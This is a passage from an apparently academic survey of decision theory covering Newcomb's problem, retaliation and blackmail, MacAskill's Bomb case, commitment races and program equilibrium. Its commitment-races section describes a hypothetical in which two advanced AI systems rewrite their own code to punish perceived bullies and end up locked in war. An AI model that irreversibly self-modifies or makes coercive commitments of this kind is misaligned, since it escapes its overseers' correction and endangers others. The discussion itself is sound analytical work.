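Schwarz asks why the agent has to suppose anything impossible when she could suppose that she is the kind of agent who retaliates in this situation. That might be false, but it is possible, just as a right-handed person could have been left-handed. If it were true, and the attacker had studied her, he would probably have noticed and held back. This seems to be enough for a defender. It gives the figures of −6 and −45 without requiring her to suppose anything false about arithmetic, although she must still ignore the fact of the attack when she uses them. So the case for retaliating doesn't depend on logical counterfactuals.

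The substitute works less well for the twins. If one twin were a different kind of agent, nothing would obviously follow about the other, who is in a separate room and has never studied her. FDT's supporters want the twins' choices to change together, which seems to require a supposition about the procedure that the twins share. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* gives up on defining when two algorithms are the same and sets aside logical counterfactuals. Its sketch of FDT is meant to avoid the theoretical problems that Schwarz and MacAskill raised, but it does not resolve the hard cases about similarity.

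*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) presents a theory of learning programs that use the same model to predict both their observations and their own acts. Learning programs normally predict only their observations and treat their acts as inputs from outside the world they are modelling. A program that also predicts its own acts has to be uncertain about itself, as it is about everything else. If it assigns some probability to another program running a similar algorithm, its own act becomes evidence about what the other will do, and programs of this kind can cooperate where ordinary ones would not.

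This removes the need to suppose that a computation has an output it doesn't have. Before it acts, the program gives some probability to each of its possible acts, so it can use ordinary conditional probabilities to work out what is likely given each one. EDT does the same, and the approach shares a limit with it. A program that reasons this way may cooperate with its twin and take one box. But if it has seen the attack, and no further encounters depend on what it does, the attack is certain whichever act it considers, so it yields.

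## Whether faring better shows that a choice is rational

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine hearing that a beloved daughter follows functional decision theory (FDT). They say this would be great news, since people who follow FDT get more of what they want, and they find it odd that another theory might still be correct. One-boxers made a similar argument before FDT existed, asking two-boxers why they aren't rich if they are so smart. Someone who reliably retaliates could ask the same of a defender who yields.

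### The taunt as an argument

Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, sets out two versions of the argument. The simpler one is:

1. In Newcomb's problem, taking one box has the highest expected return.
2. An option is rational if and only if it has the highest expected return.
3. So taking one box is the only rational option.

"Expected return" here means what people get on average given that they choose that option. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that a rational choice maximizes this quantity. The second premise therefore assumes EDT, and a follower of causal decision theory (CDT) will reject that premise.

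Wells prefers to state the argument as an inference to the best explanation:

1. In Newcomb's problem, people who follow EDT are richer on average than people who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not.
3. So EDT gives rational advice there and CDT does not.

The argument for threats has the same form. Against an attacker whose forecasts are 90% accurate, defenders who would retaliate average −6 and defenders who would yield average −45. The proposed explanation for this difference is that retaliating is rational. Schwarz notes in *Why ain'cha rich?* that the argument from faring better is the only argument for one-boxing that Ahmed discusses at any length in his book.

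In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis answers that two-boxers never had a choice about the million. When they chose, there was no million for them to take, because "the riches were reserved for the irrational". He prefers to say that the forecaster "pre-rewards" irrationality, since he doesn't mean that the irrational act causes the reward.

Lewis then asks whether one-boxers have to accept this, and he regretfully concludes that they don't. He tries to imagine a forecaster who leaves a million only for people he expects to make the choice that EDT counts as irrational. If that choice is taking one box, then once the forecaster has announced his policy, taking one box is excellent news, so EDT recommends it. The same holds for taking both boxes, so no such forecaster is possible. A follower of EDT can therefore never be sure, when she chooses, that riches go with the option her theory rejects, whereas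 a follower of CDT in Newcomb's problem is sure of this. Lewis calls the result a standoff. *Richness and rationality* also defends the view that the argument doesn't settle whether CDT is adequate.

One rejoinder is that the forecaster doesn't reward irrationality. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, points out that the forecaster rewards people he expects to take one box, whatever their reasons, so someone who takes one box out of superstition does as well as a careful follower of EDT. By contrast, if a demon killed everyone who believed in CDT, their deaths wouldn't be evidence for or against the theory. Greene compares judging CDT by those deaths to judging a flu drug by a trial in which somebody poisoned the patients who took it.

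Greene is right about this, and the point also applies to threats. An attacker strikes defenders he expects to yield, whichever theory leads them to do so. But Lewis's reply still holds, because it requires only that the million was already there or already missing when each person chose. Greene himself thinks causal theorists should accept that rational agents end up poorer in such cases.

### Whose results to compare

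Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* presents the dispute as a conversation between two game-show contestants. Erica took one box and won $1 million, Chloe took both and won $1,000, and the forecaster is 90% reliable. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. She reminds Erica of an earlier round with transparent boxes, in which both women saw that the million was missing. Another contestant, Fred, saw $1 million and took only that, leaving $1,000 behind. Erica agrees that Fred chose badly, though he ended up richer than she did. She explains that Fred had different evidence, so he was making a different choice.

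Erica's rule is to compare people who have the same options, evidence, probabilities and desires. She and Chloe had all of these in common in the final round. Chloe wants to compare choices made when the million is there equally often. The average winnings are:

| | Million there in 90% of games | Million there in 10% of games |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $900,000 | $100,000 |
| Take both boxes | $901,000 | $101,000 |

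Erica and Chloe agree on every number in the table but compare them differently. One-boxers can expect to face the games in the left-hand column and two-boxers those in the right-hand column, so Erica compares $900,000 with $101,000. Chloe compares figures within a column, where taking both boxes is always $1,000 better.

Chloe's rule counts both choices as irrational in a game with two doors. The forecaster, now 80% reliable, leaves $100 behind whichever door he expects a contestant not to choose. Someone who always picks the black door averages $20, but would have averaged $80 by picking the white door in the same games. The reverse holds for someone who always picks white. Chloe eventually adopts a new causal theory, on which the sign of rationality is how much wealth one's choices create over the long run, not how much one ends up with.

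Wells supports Chloe with a case about eye colour. An observer puts $1 million in the opaque box if he judges that you have blue eyes, and you know what colour your eyes are. If blue-eyed people tend to take one box and everyone else tends to take both, the one-boxers will be far richer, yet each of them gives up $1,000 by leaving the other box. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different if the forecaster scans brains for some property that one-boxers tend to have.

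*Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem* calls this sort of reply the "opportunity defence". In a Frankfurt case, a person does something of his own accord that a hidden controller would otherwise have made him do. The paper argues that anyone who accepts the usual claim about how such a person lacks opportunities cannot also use the defence for two-boxers.

A simpler reason to doubt the comparison with eye colour is that becoming a one-boxer doesn't change a person's eye colour, but a property that a forecaster can use to predict her choices may well depend on how she came to make them. If she had settled on taking one box long before the scan, the result might have been different. But that only supports becoming a one-boxer before the scan, which causal theorists already accept.

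Wells also describes a case in which everybody has the same opportunities and followers of EDT still do worse. A fair coin determines whether a box holds a $6,000 cheque or a $4,000 bill. You can take the box for free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, taking it for free gains $1,000 and paying for it loses $2,000.

There is also a light, which a forecaster sets after predicting whether you will pay. He turns it on if the box holds the cheque and he expects you to take it for free. He turns it off if the box holds the bill and he expects you to pay. Otherwise he tosses a coin. If he is never wrong and the light is on, the values under EDT are

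pay: 6,000 − 3,000 = $3,000

take for free: 2/3 × 6,000 − 1/3 × 4,000 = $2,667

If the light is on, paying looks better because a payer can then be certain of the cheque. If the light is off, paying is worth about −$3,667 and taking the box for free −$4,000, so a follower of EDT pays in that case too. She can foresee that she will pay either way, so if she is offered the chance to choose without seeing the light for a $2,000 fee, she accepts. She then takes the box for free and loses $1,000 on average. A follower of CDT looks at the light, takes the box for free and gains $1,000 on average.

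A follower of EDT can still appeal to Erica's rule. Among people who see the light on, those who pay do better than those who don't, and the same is true when it is off. This position is consistent, as it was with the termite letter. But a follower of EDT cannot also argue against CDT by pointing to who ends up richer, because in this game followers of CDT do.

### Testing theories as one tests medicines

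Greene agrees that the taunt doesn't vindicate EDT, because EDT's success doesn't generalize. When both boxes are transparent, followers of EDT and CDT take both boxes and usually find only the thousand. Someone who followed a theory that recommends leaving the thousand would usually find the million, and could direct the same taunt at both groups.

Greene wants a "success-first" theory, whose followers do well across such cases. He proposes to study theories of choice as a pharmacist studies drugs, by changing one thing and seeing what follows. The experiments are imaginary, and their results follow from the description of each problem. He assumes that people have accurate beliefs and unlimited ability to calculate, so that nobody fails because they lack information or can't work out the answer. He also requires that rewards and penalties depend on which theory someone follows only through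 what it leads her to do.

This last condition helps clarify Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that FDT appears superior in "fair" problems, where the outcome depends only on the agent's behaviour. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that they cannot define this class. He adds that in a world where people burn followers of FDT at the stake, you would want your daughter to follow any other theory. Greene's condition excludes that world for a reason unrelated to favouring FDT.

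An experiment's result depends on what it varies. If Greene varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes yields $1,000 more than taking one, whether or not the boxes are transparent. If he varies the theory and starts the experiment when someone could first adopt it, theories that recommend one box do better, because adopting one of them affects the forecast. A follower of EDT can instead record how people who perform each act fare, without holding the forecast fixed. This experiment favours taking one box when the boxes are opaque and both when they are transparent. Greene concludes that a causal theorist can take one box and still reason causally, as long as she reasons about the effects of theories.

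Schelling had earlier made a similar argument about a game in which two people in separate rooms each name heads or tails and win a prize if they match. Standard game theory gives them no reason to prefer either side, and if they choose at random they win half the time. In practice most people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling thought the best rule anyone can find for such a game is rational, whatever the reasoning behind it.

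Greene's approach differs from FDT when the forecaster made the prediction before the agent was born. No theory she adopts could influence that forecast, so Greene thinks an experiment on this case would test whatever produced her, not her rationality. He also criticizes earlier success-first theories. McClennen's resolute chooser takes both boxes if nobody warned her about the forecast. Meacham's agent would need to know how likely it seemed, before she had any evidence, that the forecast had not yet been made. Greene suspects that no theory does best in every problem.

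Greene justifies testing theories instead of acts by arguing that, once people have the same abilities, beliefs and luck, it is odd for rationality to be a further handicap. MacAskill prefers to assess acts, characters and rules separately, using CDT for all of them. On this "global" view, cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma may be the wrong act even though it is best to be the sort of person who cooperates. Kavka and Lewis said much the same about retaliation. If they are right, Greene has identified good theories to adopt, but whether a particular act is rational remains open.

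Greene's kind of test is clearly useful to someone programming an artificial agent. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) compares learning programs on Newcomb's problem by the reward they obtain. That makes sense for someone deciding which program to run, but a person already standing at the boxes has a different decision to make, which is whether to take one box or both.

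### A theorem about which theory to teach

Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, gives a similar test a mathematical form. A policy-maker can get everyone in a population to follow the same theory, perhaps through education, and wants the highest average utility. Sjölander scores each theory d by

E(U(d))

where U(d) is the utility that a randomly chosen person would get if her theory were d.

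In Sjölander's framework, a follower of EDT picks the act whose performers do best on average. A follower of CDT picks the act that would produce the best average if everyone performed it. He adds a new theory, personal decision theory (PDT), under which each person picks the act that she expects to be best for her in particular:

act = argmax over a of E(U(a, ε) | ε)

Here ε stands for everything that distinguishes her from other people, and she calculates the expectation from her own model of the world.

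He then makes two assumptions:

1. People have correct models of whatever their theory requires. Followers of EDT and CDT know the relevant averages, and followers of PDT know exactly what each act would bring them.
2. A person's theory affects her utility only through what she does.

Given both assumptions, Sjölander proves that no theory scores higher than PDT, and that CDT scores at least as high as any theory, including EDT, that has everybody do the same thing. If only acts matter, each person does her own best act under PDT, while everybody does the best common act under CDT. Suppose 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off not smoking, and each gets 1 from her better option and 0 from the other. The average is 0.6 under CDT, because everyone smokes, and 1 under PDT, because each person does what suits her.

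PDT's success is less impressive than it sounds, since under the first assumption its followers know exactly how each option would turn out for them. The theorem also does not settle Newcomb's problem, because there a person's theory may influence the forecast as well as her act, which would violate the second assumption.

Sjölander works out what happens then. Followers of CDT and PDT take both boxes, and followers of EDT take one if the forecaster is good enough. Let Δ be the amount by which the probability of a "two boxes" forecast would rise if people followed CDT instead of EDT. Following CDT gains the visible $1,000 and costs Δ times the million, so CDT comes out ahead only if

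Δ < 1,000 / 1,000,000 = 0.001

If the forecaster looks only at something that a person's decision theory cannot change, such as age, Δ is 0 and followers of CDT are $1,000 richer on average. If he detects people's theories and is right 90% of the time, Δ is 0.8 and followers of EDT are $799,000 richer. Who fares better therefore depends on how the forecaster works, which most versions of the puzzle don't specify.

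The theorem applies even less to threats. Sjölander considers people who each make a single decision independently of the others, whereas an attacker and a defender respond to each other. Sjölander also takes the point of view of a policy-maker who acts before any forecast. The theorem does not show that someone who has seen the forecast's result should evaluate her options from that point of view.

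### A bomb in plain view

MacAskill's Bomb case shows how much someone who adopts that point of view may have to give up. You must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and if you take it you will certainly burn slowly to death. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead forecaster predicted your choice by running a simulation of you. If she predicted Right, she put a bomb in Left, and if she predicted Left, she left it empty. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She left a note saying she predicted you would take Right. You are the last person in the universe, so you have no reputation to protect and will face no further forecasts.

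Let D be how bad it would be to burn to death, measured in dollars. Before the forecast, the expected losses are

plan to take Left: D / 10²⁴

plan to take Right: 100

Left is the better plan unless D exceeds 10²⁶ dollars. If D were $10 million, the risk in that plan would cost far less than a cent. So FDT recommends taking Left, even when you can see the bomb. CDT and EDT both recommend paying the $100.

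MacAskill thinks FDT here breaks a principle that any theory of choice should respect, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. If you are certain what each option will bring you, you should choose the one that brings the most utility. In this case you are certain that one option means losing $100 and the other means burning to death, so the principle requires you to choose losing the $100.

The case also shows that which choice does better depends on which people one compares. Among people who see a bomb, those who take Right lose $100 and those who take Left die. They all have the same options, evidence and boxes, so Erica and Chloe would both advise taking Right. Left does better only if one compares everyone disposed to take Left with everyone disposed to take Right, including the vast majority of the Left group who never see a bomb.

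Defenders of FDT make that comparison deliberately. In a comment on MacAskill's draft, Abram Demski said that FDT is supposed to do well as judged by the probabilities at the start of the problem. A reply published with the critique compares someone who objects to taking Left with a gambler who complains after losing a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, even though the bet was still a good one.

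The gambler, however, has nothing left to decide, while you can still pay $100 and live. The cases would be alike only if the gambler could take back his stake after seeing the dice, and few people would then advise him to leave it. The reply explains why it would be good to be someone who takes Left, but not why you should take Left now.

MacAskill also objects to relying on the starting probabilities in everyday choices. Suppose you expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He says avocado is still the best choice by your original expectations. The defenders can rightly reply that the best plan at the start was to eat whichever you turned out to prefer, and following that plan now means choosing hummus. Planning in advance allows for new evidence, and leads to strange choices only when somebody else has acted on a forecast of how you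 would respond to that evidence.

Another reply depends on what the simulated version of you saw. If it saw no bomb, you can plan to take Left when Left is empty and Right when Left holds a bomb. The forecaster will then almost always leave Left empty, and if she errs, you pay $100 and survive. FDT recommends this plan too. The conflict arises only if the simulation also saw a bomb. In that case you may be the simulation, and taking Left would save the real person $100. But someone who cares only about herself, and not her copies, would still take Right.

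A defender under attack faces a milder version of the same conflict. Yielding would leave her with −50. If forecasts are 90% accurate, she is attacked 10% of the time if she plans to retaliate and 90% of the time if she plans to yield. Since 0.1 × 450 equals 0.9 × 50, planning to retaliate is better in advance as long as retaliating leaves her with more than −450. With accurate enough forecasts, the plan is better in advance even if it requires her to accept an arbitrarily large finite loss on the rare occasion when it fails. Someone who thinks retaliation is rational because retaliators do better on average has to explain why the same reasoning doesn't apply to the bomb, or else accept that it does, as Yudkowsky and Soares do in their theory.

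In his remaining objections, MacAskill questions whether FDT would deliver the better results. If Scots tend to take one box and the English tend to take both, and the forecaster looks only at nationality, FDT seems to recommend taking both boxes, although the one-boxers are richer. A defender of FDT can accept this, as in one published reply. The case resembles the one about eye colour.

The difficulty is where to draw the line. MacAskill imagines a physical process that influences both people's choices and the contents of the box, then gradually makes it more like a forecaster. At some point, a tiny change in the process would switch FDT's advice from taking two boxes to taking one. The published reply is that every theory has such switching points, since a small change can always alter which of two nearly equal options is better. But little depends on a choice between nearly equal options,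 whereas in MacAskill's series the value of taking one box would jump by close to a million dollars. FDT could avoid the jump if its notion of similarity between procedures came in degrees.

MacAskill doubts that there are facts about how similar two algorithms are. His example is a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. It might compute the negative of each sum, or people there might use the minus sign to mark positive numbers. He thinks only our interpretation determines whether the two calculators run the same algorithm. If he is right, whether a forecaster ran your algorithm is also a matter of interpretation. FDT's supporters can reply that anyone who explains minds in terms of computation needs facts of this kind too, but that doesn't explain what those facts are.

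### What people choose

The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky tested some of these choices in 1992. Eighty Princeton undergraduates played a series of games for points they could exchange for money. The games included several prisoner's dilemmas, each of which appeared in three forms at different times. The player learned that the other player had betrayed her in one form, learned that he had cooperated in another, and learned nothing about his choice in the third. The students cooperated 3% of the time after a betrayal, 16% after cooperation and 37% when they didn't know. Some of them therefore betrayed the other player when they knew his choice, whichever it was, but cooperated when they didn't know it.

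Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky gave students a version of Newcomb's problem. One box held 20 points, and the other held 250 points or nothing, depending on what a computer program had predicted from the student's earlier choices. They told the students that the program had been very successful so far. About 65% of the students took only the uncertain box.

This pattern resembles what EDT can recommend, which is to cooperate with someone who thinks as you do, but only before you learn what they have done. But the students may not have reasoned that way. Shafir and Tversky suggested that people sometimes act as if their choice could influence an outcome that is already settled, even though they don't really believe it can. They called this quasi-magical thinking.

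Professional philosophers lean the other way, as the 2020 figures given at the start show. Those figures come from the PhilPapers survey, which David Bourget and David Chalmers ran online. It received 1,785 responses from a target group of 7,685 philosophers. Taking two boxes was also more popular than taking one in the 2009 survey, by 31.4% to 21.3%.

Neither result shows which choice is rational. Most students took one box, while more philosophers favoured two boxes than one, so anyone who wants to settle the question by popularity must first decide which group to count. Philosophers have thought about the problem for longer, but many of them learned it from teachers who already had a view. The students had points at stake, while the philosophers were only stating an opinion. People also make systematic mistakes about probability, and we don't revise probability theory to fit those mistakes.

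The totals also group together people who disagree. Followers of EDT, followers of FDT and Spohn all take one box, but for different reasons. They disagree about what to do once the boxes are transparent or the attack has happened, so we can't tell from their answers about two closed boxes which of them would retaliate.

The numbers do matter to an attacker, because how far he can rely on a forecast depends on how common retaliators are.

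## When both sides can commit or read each other

So far, only one side has forecast what the other will do. But a defender can also try to predict an attacker, and attackers would like her to treat their plans as fixed. Once each side acts on a forecast of the other, both have a reason to commit to a plan first, and it is no longer clear who should back down.

### Two drivers

In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other on a narrow road. Each can either yield by swerving or keep going straight. The first driver's payoff comes first in each cell.

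| | Second driver yields | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver yields | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

Each driver wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The first driver yields in one equilibrium and the second yields in another, and nothing about the drivers favours either equilibrium. In a third, each driver goes straight with probability 1/10, which makes going straight and yielding equally good for the other. Both then average −0.1, and they crash in one game out of a hundred.

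A driver who can commit does better. If she throws her steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching, he has to choose between −1 and −10, so he yields and she gets 1. The general who burned his bridge did much the same, but his enemy had no way to commit. Here both drivers can commit, and if both throw out their wheels before either notices what the other has done, they crash and get −10 each.

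A driver who is about to commit therefore has to consider whether the other has already done so out of her sight. Let c be the probability that he has. If he hasn't, he will see her commitment and yield, so committing is worth

−10c + 1 × (1 − c) = 1 − 11c

The value of waiting depends on what she expects the other driver to do if he hasn't yet committed. If he would be content for both of them to yield, waiting is worth −c, and she should commit only if c is below 1/10. If he will commit at the first opportunity, waiting gets her −1 whether or not he has already committed, and she should commit whenever c is below 2/11, or about 0.18. Expecting him to commit therefore makes her willing to accept nearly twice the risk of a crash, and he has the same reason to hurry.

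Skill at forecasting can be a handicap in this game. Suppose neither driver can commit or see the other's choice in time, but the second is a perfect forecaster and the first knows it. If she goes straight, he will have foreseen that and yielded. Followers of evidential decision theory (EDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) therefore go straight and get 1, and he gets −1. (A follower of causal decision theory, or CDT, holds his choice fixed, so she goes straight only if she already expects him to yield.)

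### The race to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, worries about how such incentives would affect consequentialists, by which he means agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and ignore how their present options came about. Such an agent will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and will give in to any credible threat unless doing so would invite too many more threats. Kokotajlo calls these agents both bullies and cowards, and argues that whichever of them commits first can control the ones who commit later.

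Who is "first" here depends on what each agent has learned about the others by the time she settles on a plan, not on clock time. Suppose Ann makes her plan in the morning after correctly predicting Bob's, and Bob makes his in the evening without considering Ann. Bob is first, because Ann has fitted her plan to his.

Thinking for longer can therefore be a disadvantage. More thought usually improves a plan, but an agent may also work out what her rival has committed to, and if she is a consequentialist, she will then give way. She can avoid this by committing before she understands the situation very well. Kokotajlo compares this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take the larger share of a pot, which ends the game, or let the pot grow. Both gain if the pot grows for a long time, but each does best by ending the game just before the other would. Likewise,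 consequentialists would all gain from learning more before they commit, but each gains by committing before the rest.

His example of a disaster involves two advanced AI systems. Each thinks about game theory for a while and then rewrites itself to resist bullies and punish them heavily, but they have slightly different ideas of what bullying is. One counts any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other counts any demand for more than the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, they are locked into war.

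Both standards are reasonable, but they can conflict. Suppose two parties have 20 units to divide, the second can use only 10, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. The Nash solution maximizes the product of their gains, which gives them 10 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have got, so the first gets 13⅓ and the second 6⅔. If each has committed to the standard that favours it, their demands add up to 23⅓, which is more than the 20 available, and both get nothing.

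Kokotajlo argues that agents clever enough to be dangerous might still make such a stupid commitment, because the pressure to commit comes early, when they may not yet be clever in the relevant ways. Another objection is that devastating threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. He thinks they may be less rare among AI systems, because a program can commit itself by altering its own code, and some systems may be hard to retaliate against. He adds that people do fight and make brutal threats, especially where there is no government.

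Kokotajlo also regards adopting updateless decision theory, the forerunner of FDT, as making many commitments at once. If he is right, an agent cannot escape the race by adopting FDT, because her plans depend on what she believed when she adopted it. When he first learned about updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he had no way to bind himself to it.

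He describes his claims as weakly held and isn't certain that the problem is a big one. The argument needs commitments that are irreversible and make no allowance for finding that the other side has committed too. Few human commitments are like that. For example, a driver who has no steering wheel can usually still brake. But the argument doesn't require anyone to be malicious or confused about game theory, and the two AI systems in the example were only trying to protect themselves.

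### Refusing to pay

Yudkowsky and Soares present resistance to blackmail as one of FDT's advantages. In their main example, a blackmailer has information that incriminates both her and her victim, and she has written a program to publish it. Publication would cost each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim within 24 hours can stop it. She predicts perfectly whether the victim would pay, and she runs the program only if he would.

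Unlike the letter about termites, this one describes a danger that paying removes. A victim who follows CDT or EDT therefore pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can foresee this, so she knows it is safe to blackmail him. A victim who follows FDT would refuse, because he compares two outputs of his decision procedure. If it outputs "pay", he gets the letter and loses $1,000. If it outputs "refuse", the blackmailer foresees that and never runs the program, so no letter arrives.

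Now suppose the blackmailer sometimes makes mistakes, and let e be the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. The expected losses are

pay: 1,000

refuse: 1,000,000e

Refusing is better as long as e is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, a refuser expects to lose $900, so under FDT he refuses even with the letter in his hand, knowing that the forecast was wrong and that he is about to lose $1,000,000. At 0.11% he would expect to lose $1,100, so he pays. (Yudkowsky and Soares print 0.011% for the second case, which looks like a slip.)

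This blackmailer is easy to deter, because she gains $1,000 if the victim pays and loses $1,000,000 if he doesn't. She needs to be more than 99.9% sure of payment before running the program is worth the risk. A victim who refused one time in a thousand, by a random draw she couldn't foresee, would make the scheme unprofitable.

All of this assumes that she responds to the forecast. Suppose she has instead committed to running the program against everybody, whatever she expects them to do. Under FDT, a victim who knows this pays, just as a defender yields to an attacker who ignores forecasts. The blackmailer's payoff comes first in each cell, in dollars:

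| | Victim refuses every blackmailer | Victim refuses only those who respond to forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Blackmailer responds to the forecast | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Blackmailer runs the program regardless | −1,000,000, −1,000,000 | 1,000, −1,000 |

The table has the same structure as the attacker-defender game. Running the program regardless corresponds to attacking, and refusing every blackmailer corresponds to retaliating. Refusing everyone deters the blackmailer if she learns of it in time, but it is weakly dominated, and it is disastrous against someone who has already committed. The same conflict has come back as a choice between policies, although FDT was supposed to have dealt with the threat.

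A few committed blackmailers are enough to change whether the victim should pay. Let k be the share of blackmailers who will blackmail him whether or not they expect him to pay, and suppose he can't tell them from the rest. Refusing then costs him $1,000,000k on average, and paying costs $1,000, so under FDT he should pay once k exceeds one in a thousand. If he is going to pay, the blackmailers who respond to forecasts will blackmail him too.

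The blackmailer might also follow FDT. She then asks what would happen if her own procedure output "run the program regardless". If victims can foresee that and will pay, she gains $1,000. So the reasoning that supports refusing threats also seems to support making threats that others will not refuse. Each party would like to keep its own policy fixed and have the other adjust to it.

FDT avoids this difficulty when the parties want the same thing or reason identically. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine ten people who each receive $1,000,000 only if all ten spend $1,000 each on voting. Followers of FDT who know that they reason alike all vote. Two drivers in a game of chicken who run the same procedure both yield. If each went straight with probability p, the expected gains from winning and losses from losing would cancel out, leaving each driver an expected payoff of −10p², which is highest when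 p is 0.

If the two drivers reason differently, each can assume that her own procedure comes first and that the other driver predicts it and adapts. FDT's graph should then presumably have one arrow from her procedure to his choice and another from his procedure to hers, which makes the calculation circular.

### Proposals for breaking the symmetry

One idea is to treat threats differently from ordinary demands. On this view, a threat is an offer to do something harmful that an agent would have no reason to do except to influence another. An agent could refuse to give in to any such threat and never make one itself. Gauthier's later theory, which allows assurances but not most threats, has a similar result. But it is hard to decide what an agent would have done if it weren't trying to influence the other. Workers who announce a strike might be threatening their employer, or they might just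 be declining to sell their labour at the present price. Two agents who draw this line in different places are in the same position as Kokotajlo's AI systems.

A cleverer proposal is to accept an unfair demand often enough to avoid most fights, but not quite often enough for the demand to benefit whoever makes it. Suppose again that there are 20 units to divide, and the second party thinks 10 each is fair. If the first demands 13⅓, the second accepts with a probability just below 3/4. The first then averages slightly less than the 10 it could have had by asking for an even split. The second averages about 5, compared with 6⅔ if it always accepted. If the first party's demand was an honest mistake about fairness, the two parties lose the whole 20 units only about a quarter of the time, whereas they would lose them every time if the second always refused.

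The same method works in chicken. A driver who faces a committed opponent can go straight with a probability just above 1/11. The opponent's expected payoff is then slightly below 0, the payoff he would get if both yielded, so an opponent who knows her policy has a reason not to commit. Her own expected payoff against a committed opponent falls from −1 to about −1.8. If he commits without learning her policy, it can't deter him, and they may still crash. Like a defender after a failed threat, she would then be carrying out a costly plan that can no longer do any good.

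Proposals about when to think also face a timing problem. An agent might study bargaining in general for as long as she likes but avoid thinking about particular rivals until she has settled on a policy. That would let her commit more wisely without giving way to anyone. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), similarly relied on the idea that one can resist a rival's influence by not simulating him before committing. Within days its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the solution might work for a narrower purpose. If both sides have raced and their commitments overlap a little, it would keep that overlap from turning into a disaster.

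The randomizing policy seems the most useful of these, because it limits the damage without requiring the two sides to agree about what is fair. None of these policies protects an agent from a rival who committed early to never compromising because he thought that being willing to compromise would weaken his bargaining position. His commitment may have looked as good in advance as the agent's did. How common such rivals are is an empirical question that decision theory alone can't answer.

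### Programs that read each other

Part of the danger comes from each side having to guess what the other has settled on. Computer scientists have studied games that remove this guesswork by having each player submit a program that can read the other's program before it moves. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, traces this work to Moshe Tennenholtz, who introduced program equilibrium in 2004. Programs are in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

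Suppose two players in a prisoner's dilemma each submit a program that can read the other's text and choose a move. Each player gets 2 if both programs cooperate and 1 if both betray, while a player whose program betrays a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the other with 0. One possible program cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 2. A player who switches to a different program is betrayed and gets at most 1. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, even though the players meet only once and care only about themselves.

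This program's weakness is that it recognises only its own text. If someone renames its variables, the original and the renamed version will defect against each other even though they work the same way.

In 2014 Mihaly Barasz and colleagues found a way around this, using programs that search for proofs. One of these, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and betrays otherwise. FairBot can't be exploited, provided the axioms it reasons from prove only truths. But it is hard to see what two FairBots would do together, since each one's move depends on whether it can prove that the other will cooperate.

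Löb's theorem shows that two programs will both cooperate if each searches long enough for a proof that the other cooperates, and cooperates when it finds one. The theorem concerns theories such as Peano arithmetic, which can express claims about what they themselves can prove. If such a theory proves "if P is provable, then P is true", it also proves P. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. If P is provable, each program will find a proof that the other cooperates and will therefore cooperate, so P is true. The theory can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it also proves P. Both programs therefore find the proof and cooperate, even if their code differs.

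The word "provable" makes mutual cooperation the only possible outcome. Without it, as Glass points out, two players who each follow the rule "cooperate if and only if the other would" could both cooperate or both betray.

Glass notes that Barasz and colleagues made the method work only for programs written in a special fragment of provability logic. In a 2013 tournament that allowed arbitrary programs, attempts to analyse opponents failed so badly that the top three entrants ignored the other program's code and played at random. Caspar Oesterheld later proposed using simulation instead of proof. His program cooperates outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. The small probability keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

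Programs that read each other can also make other outcomes stable, including very unequal ones. In chicken, both drivers could submit a program that goes straight as the first driver and yields as the second if the other program is identical, and otherwise goes straight. The second driver gets −1, but she could do no better with another program because the first driver would still go straight. Swapping the roles in the program makes the opposite outcome equally stable. A third version can make both drivers yield, which is not an equilibrium in ordinary chicken.

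The general result, which game theorists call a folk theorem, is roughly that suitable programs can stabilise any outcome that gives each player at least as much as she could secure against an opponent trying to minimise her payoff. In chicken that amount is −1, so the theorem rules out little besides the crash. It shows that players who can read each other can sustain an agreement, but it doesn't determine which agreement they should reach or who should yield.

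Reading the other program can be a drawback. Suppose a program goes straight if it can prove that its opponent will yield, and otherwise yields. It does well enough against a copy of itself, because both yield. If it could prove that the copy would yield, the copy could prove the same about it, and both would go straight, making the proven statements false. Sound axioms allow no such proof. But against a program that always goes straight without reading its opponent, it yields and gets −1. The simpler program wins because it ignores its opponent, much as Bob did by not thinking about Ann.

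### A tournament of written strategies

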